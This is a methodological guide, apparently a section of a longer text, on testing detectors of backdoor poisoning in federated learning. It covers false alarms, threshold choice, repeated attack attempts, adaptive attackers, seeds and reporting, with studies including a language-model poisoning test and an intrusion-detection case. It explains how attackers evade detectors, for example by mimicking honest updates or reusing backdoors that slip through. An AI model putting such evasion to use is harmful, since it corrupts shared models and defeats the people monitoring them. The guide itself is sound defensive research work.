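The tester starts by writing down the four assumptions listed earlier about the attacker. The reporting checklist by Lian and colleagues adds the number of malicious participants who take part in each round.

The next step is to run the attack without any detector. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) simulated a language model trained by about 300,000 Stack Overflow users. An attack meant to lower the model's accuracy had little or no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% of the users were malicious, so any defence would have appeared to work in that test.

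Test results also depend on how the tester divides the data among participants. Khan and colleagues divided clothing images in two ways. One created groups whose members had nearly the same mix of classes, while the other drew a separate mix for each participant from a Dirichlet distribution. At the most uneven settings, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the groups and 86% with the individual mixes when there was no attack. Under attack, accuracy fell to 75% with the groups and 59% with the individual mixes, probably because the individual mixes made honest updates more varied and malicious ones harder to distinguish.

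### Measure false alarms with no attacker present

The tester then runs the detector on honest updates only, so every flag is a false alarm. The tester also trains a model without the detector to see how much the detector lowers accuracy when nobody attacks.

Showing that a detector has a low false alarm rate takes many honest updates. If it raises no false alarms on N independent honest updates, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 3/N at 95% confidence. With 300 updates, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 updates with no false alarms.

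Updates from the same participant aren't independent, so even 3,000 may be too few if they come from a handful of people. Subramanian and colleagues found that in one of their runs with very uneven data, FedMAST rejected 83% of the updates from five honest participants and 19% of those from everyone else. An overall false alarm rate would hide this difference, so the tester should count false alarms for each participant separately.

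On a live system, nobody can be sure that all the updates are honest. If an attacker takes part while the detector is learning what is normal, the detector may learn to accept the attacker's updates. Simulated participants avoid this problem but may vary less than real ones.

### Set the threshold

Many detectors give each update a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the tester has scores for 1,000 honest updates and can tolerate a false alarm rate of 2%. The tester then sets the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The false alarm rate on those 1,000 updates will be exactly 2% because the threshold was chosen to make it so, and the tester needs a second set of honest updates to check the rate.

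Whether 2% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 update in 100 is malicious, and the detector flags 90% of malicious updates and 2% of honest ones. Among 10,000 updates, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags are correct, or about 31%. In general,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the malicious share of updates, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table compares this threshold with two others for an imaginary detector.

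| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 updates | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 10% | 1,088 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 288 | 31% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 70 | 86% |

The right threshold depends on what the coordinator does when the detector flags an update. Discarding one honest update usually does little harm, so a coordinator that only discards updates may prefer the middle threshold. Expelling or accusing a participant calls for the strict threshold or a second test.

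A threshold can also go out of date. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks without a coordinator, reports that longer local training makes honest updates larger and more varied, which makes a less adaptive acceptance rule harder to calibrate. The tester should therefore measure false alarms again after a change to local training.

### Repeated attempts

A detection rate of 95% sounds high, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 updates gets through is

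$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The coordinator can reduce this by expelling participants the detector flags. But with a false alarm rate of 2%, the detector would also flag a third of honest participants at least once in 20 submissions.

| Response to a flag | Attacker gets at least one update through | Honest participant expelled within 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the update | 64% | 0% |
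| Expel after one flag | 5% | 33% |
| Expel after two flags | 10% | 6% |

Expelling after two flags looks like a good compromise here, provided that attackers can't return under new names.

The chances may not be independent, though. An attacker often trains on the same poisoned data every time, so an update that resembles one the detector missed will probably get through as well. Suppose the 95% is an average over 20 backdoors, and the detector always catches 19 of them and never catches the other. An attacker who picks one at random and uses it in 20 updates has a 5% chance of getting all 20 accepted, and otherwise gets none accepted. The average number accepted is one in both examples, but 20 accepted updates could do far more damage than one.

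Misses can also cluster in time, as they did in the first two rounds when FedMAST started without a history. An attacker who learns which updates the coordinator accepted can repeat whatever worked. The tester should therefore record which attackers the detector missed and when, as well as the average detection rate.

### Use several kinds of backdoor and data

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on three image collections. On digits and clothing, it found every attacker and flagged no honest participants. On handwriting divided by writer, it flagged nobody, so it missed every attacker but still had a false alarm rate of zero. These attacks aimed to reduce accuracy, so the results don't measure how well FLDetector detects backdoors, but they show that testing on an easy data set can be misleading.

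The test should also include different kinds of backdoor. For an image model, a reasonable set of triggers includes an artificial patch, a natural feature such as a racing stripe, and a trigger optimised for the model. The last is included because BackFed showed that removing malicious updates did little against one optimised trigger. The tester should also vary the trigger's strength and, if several attackers each plant a piece of one trigger, test the pieces separately.

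Testing against only one attack can also give the wrong idea of which parts of a detector are useful. FedMAST's drift check was essential against LGA, but it caught none of the malicious updates in the 3DFed attack, while the other tests caught all of them.

### Test an attacker who knows the detector

A test should include an adaptive attacker who knows the detector's rule and settings, including the threshold. Khan and colleagues designed such an attack against FLDetector and tried it with different data sets, training algorithms and numbers of attackers. FLDetector missed some malicious participants in every combination except one. The attack also caused it to flag honest participants in some tests.

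If an adaptive attack fails, the tester has to show that the attack was a serious attempt. The backdoor should work when there is no defence, and the malicious updates should score lower on the detector than an ordinary attacker's. The CovertLayers attack passed the first check, but FedMAST still detected it easily.

### Repeat the experiment with new seeds

A random seed can determine the model's starting parameters, the division of the data and the order in which the coordinator selects participants. Lian and colleagues warn that attacks with a split trigger often either plant the backdoor or fail, so an average attack success rate of 50% could mean that the backdoor worked almost perfectly in half the runs and not at all in the others. Publishing every run's result avoids this confusion.

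To compare two detectors, the tester should run both with the same seeds. If the same detector wins with all n seeds, the two-sided p-value of a sign test is $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three seeds and 0.03 for six. Averaging over more rounds of a single run does not replace using more seeds, because each round's model differs only slightly from the last.

### Report the results together

A detector can accept similar shares of malicious updates on two datasets, yet the attack can succeed far more often on one than the other. In Lian and colleagues' tests, FLAME accepted about a fifth of malicious updates on both clothing images and CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate was 1.7% on clothing images and 27.7% on CIFAR-10.

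A useful report gives the detection rate, acceptance rate, attack success rate, false alarm rate and clean accuracy for the same runs. It also gives the attack success rate without a defence, for comparison, and the rate after a period with only honest updates, to show whether the backdoor lasts.

### Trust scores in intrusion detection

Tusar and Sazid, in *When Does Trust Help?*, followed much of this procedure in October 2026. They studied models that classify network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. Organisations can train such a model together without sharing their traffic. A backdoored model labels malicious traffic that contains the trigger as benign.

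The researchers tested defences that compare each participant's model with a reference model trained on root data. These included FLTrust and their own method, RepGuard, which compares the models' internal representations, outputs, and accuracy on the root data.

Tusar and Sazid removed several sources of leakage, some of which had affected an earlier version of their own experiments:

- Scaling the traffic features with statistics from the whole data set gave the model information about the test data. They used only the training data.
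- Taking the root data from the participants' data made the reference unrealistically similar to honest updates. They kept the two separate.
- Some filters knew the attacker's exact trigger. They allowed this only in a separate test.

They also ran each configuration with six seeds. The table shows attack success with a strong trigger.

| Data set | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
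| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | About 100% | About 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 59% | 57% |

On the first data set, attack success also stayed near 95% with every version of RepGuard. On the second, it was low even without a defence, which the researchers attribute to a weaker classifier rather than to resistance to the backdoor. On the third, defences clearly reduced it, and one version of RepGuard brought it down to 40%, although the abstract says that no defence reduced attack success at strong trigger strengths.

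The defences were more useful against weak triggers. When the researchers varied only the trigger's strength, the attack succeeded 40% of the time at the lowest setting without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At four times that strength, it succeeded close to 100% of the time in all three cases.

At a moderate strength, attacks succeeded 49% of the time against RepGuard, but only 12% of the time when RepGuard could test models on the attacker's exact trigger. For a coordinator who doesn't have the trigger, only the 49% figure is relevant.

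Tusar and Sazid also tested adding noise during training to protect the privacy of individual records. They measured the privacy guarantee by ε, with lower values meaning stronger privacy. As ε fell from 16.5 to 0.32, attack success fell from 90% to 73%, while macro-F1, a measure of classification quality averaged over the classes, fell only from 0.654 to 0.623. The noise may have weakened the backdoor a little but didn't remove it.

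The adaptive attacker in the RepGuard test trained its model to process clean traffic in much the same way as the shared model. This didn't help it against RepGuard, where its attack success was 39%, compared with 40% for the ordinary attacker. Without a defence, its attack success was also slightly lower, at 79% compared with 84%, so trying to look normal may have weakened the backdoor itself. The researchers acknowledge that recent attacks are stronger.

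Running six seeds instead of three changed some of the conclusions. With very uneven data, average attack success against RepGuard rose from 36% to 48%. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a large advantage over FLTrust was significant with three seeds but not with six.

These experiments used ten participants, a small network and one family of triggers, and the two main setups lasted only three and five rounds. The paper doesn't report detection or false alarm rates, so it shows how well the defences limit a backdoor but not how reliably they identify attackers.

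### Gaps in 183 published evaluations

Many of these problems are common across backdoor research. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The five most commonly tested attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

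Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with existing image defences, using their default settings. One defence, AIBD, kept attack success close to zero on CIFAR-100 when 1% or less of the data was poisoned, but its models averaged only 3.6% accuracy even when trained on unpoisoned data. Metasift had an accuracy of 12.6% in the same test, but on ImageNet-1K it kept accuracy around 71% and almost no attacks succeeded. In ten repeated runs of one configuration, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Tuning each defence might have improved some of these results.

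The experiments didn't involve federated training, but most of the lessons apply to it. Khan and colleagues found similar problems in 50 papers on federated defences against backdoors and other kinds of poisoning. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, half gave participants similarly distributed data, and 40% used simple attacks. Only 24% tested with very many devices, and 4% measured how well the model worked for individual participants.

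Nearly 60% of the defences in the larger review inspect or repair a finished model, so their results don't show whether a coordinator could recognise one malicious update. The share of poisoned training data is also less informative when many parties train together, because the same 1% could come from one participant or be spread across all of them.

### Checklist for a claimed detection rate

- Does the attack work without the detector? With few attackers, plain averaging withstood the attack in the Stack Overflow test.
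- Who receives the false alarms? FedMAST rejected 83% of the updates from five honest participants in one run.
- What share of flags would be correct at a realistic attack rate? A detector with 90% detection and 2% false alarms is right about 31% of the time if 1 update in 100 is malicious.
- Do the misses cluster? With 95% detection, the attacker might succeed once in 20 attempts or find a backdoor that works every time.
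- Did the test include difficult data and strong triggers? FLDetector was perfect on digits and missed every attacker on handwriting.
- Did the detector have information that a coordinator would lack? Knowing the trigger cut attack success from 49% to 12%.
- Was the adaptive attacker a serious threat? CovertLayers was easy for FedMAST to detect.
- How many seeds did the researchers use? One of RepGuard's apparent advantages lost its significance when the number rose from three to six.
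- Does the report also give acceptance, attack success and clean accuracy? FLAME accepted about a fifth of malicious updates on two data sets, but attack success was 1.7% on one and 27.7% on the other.
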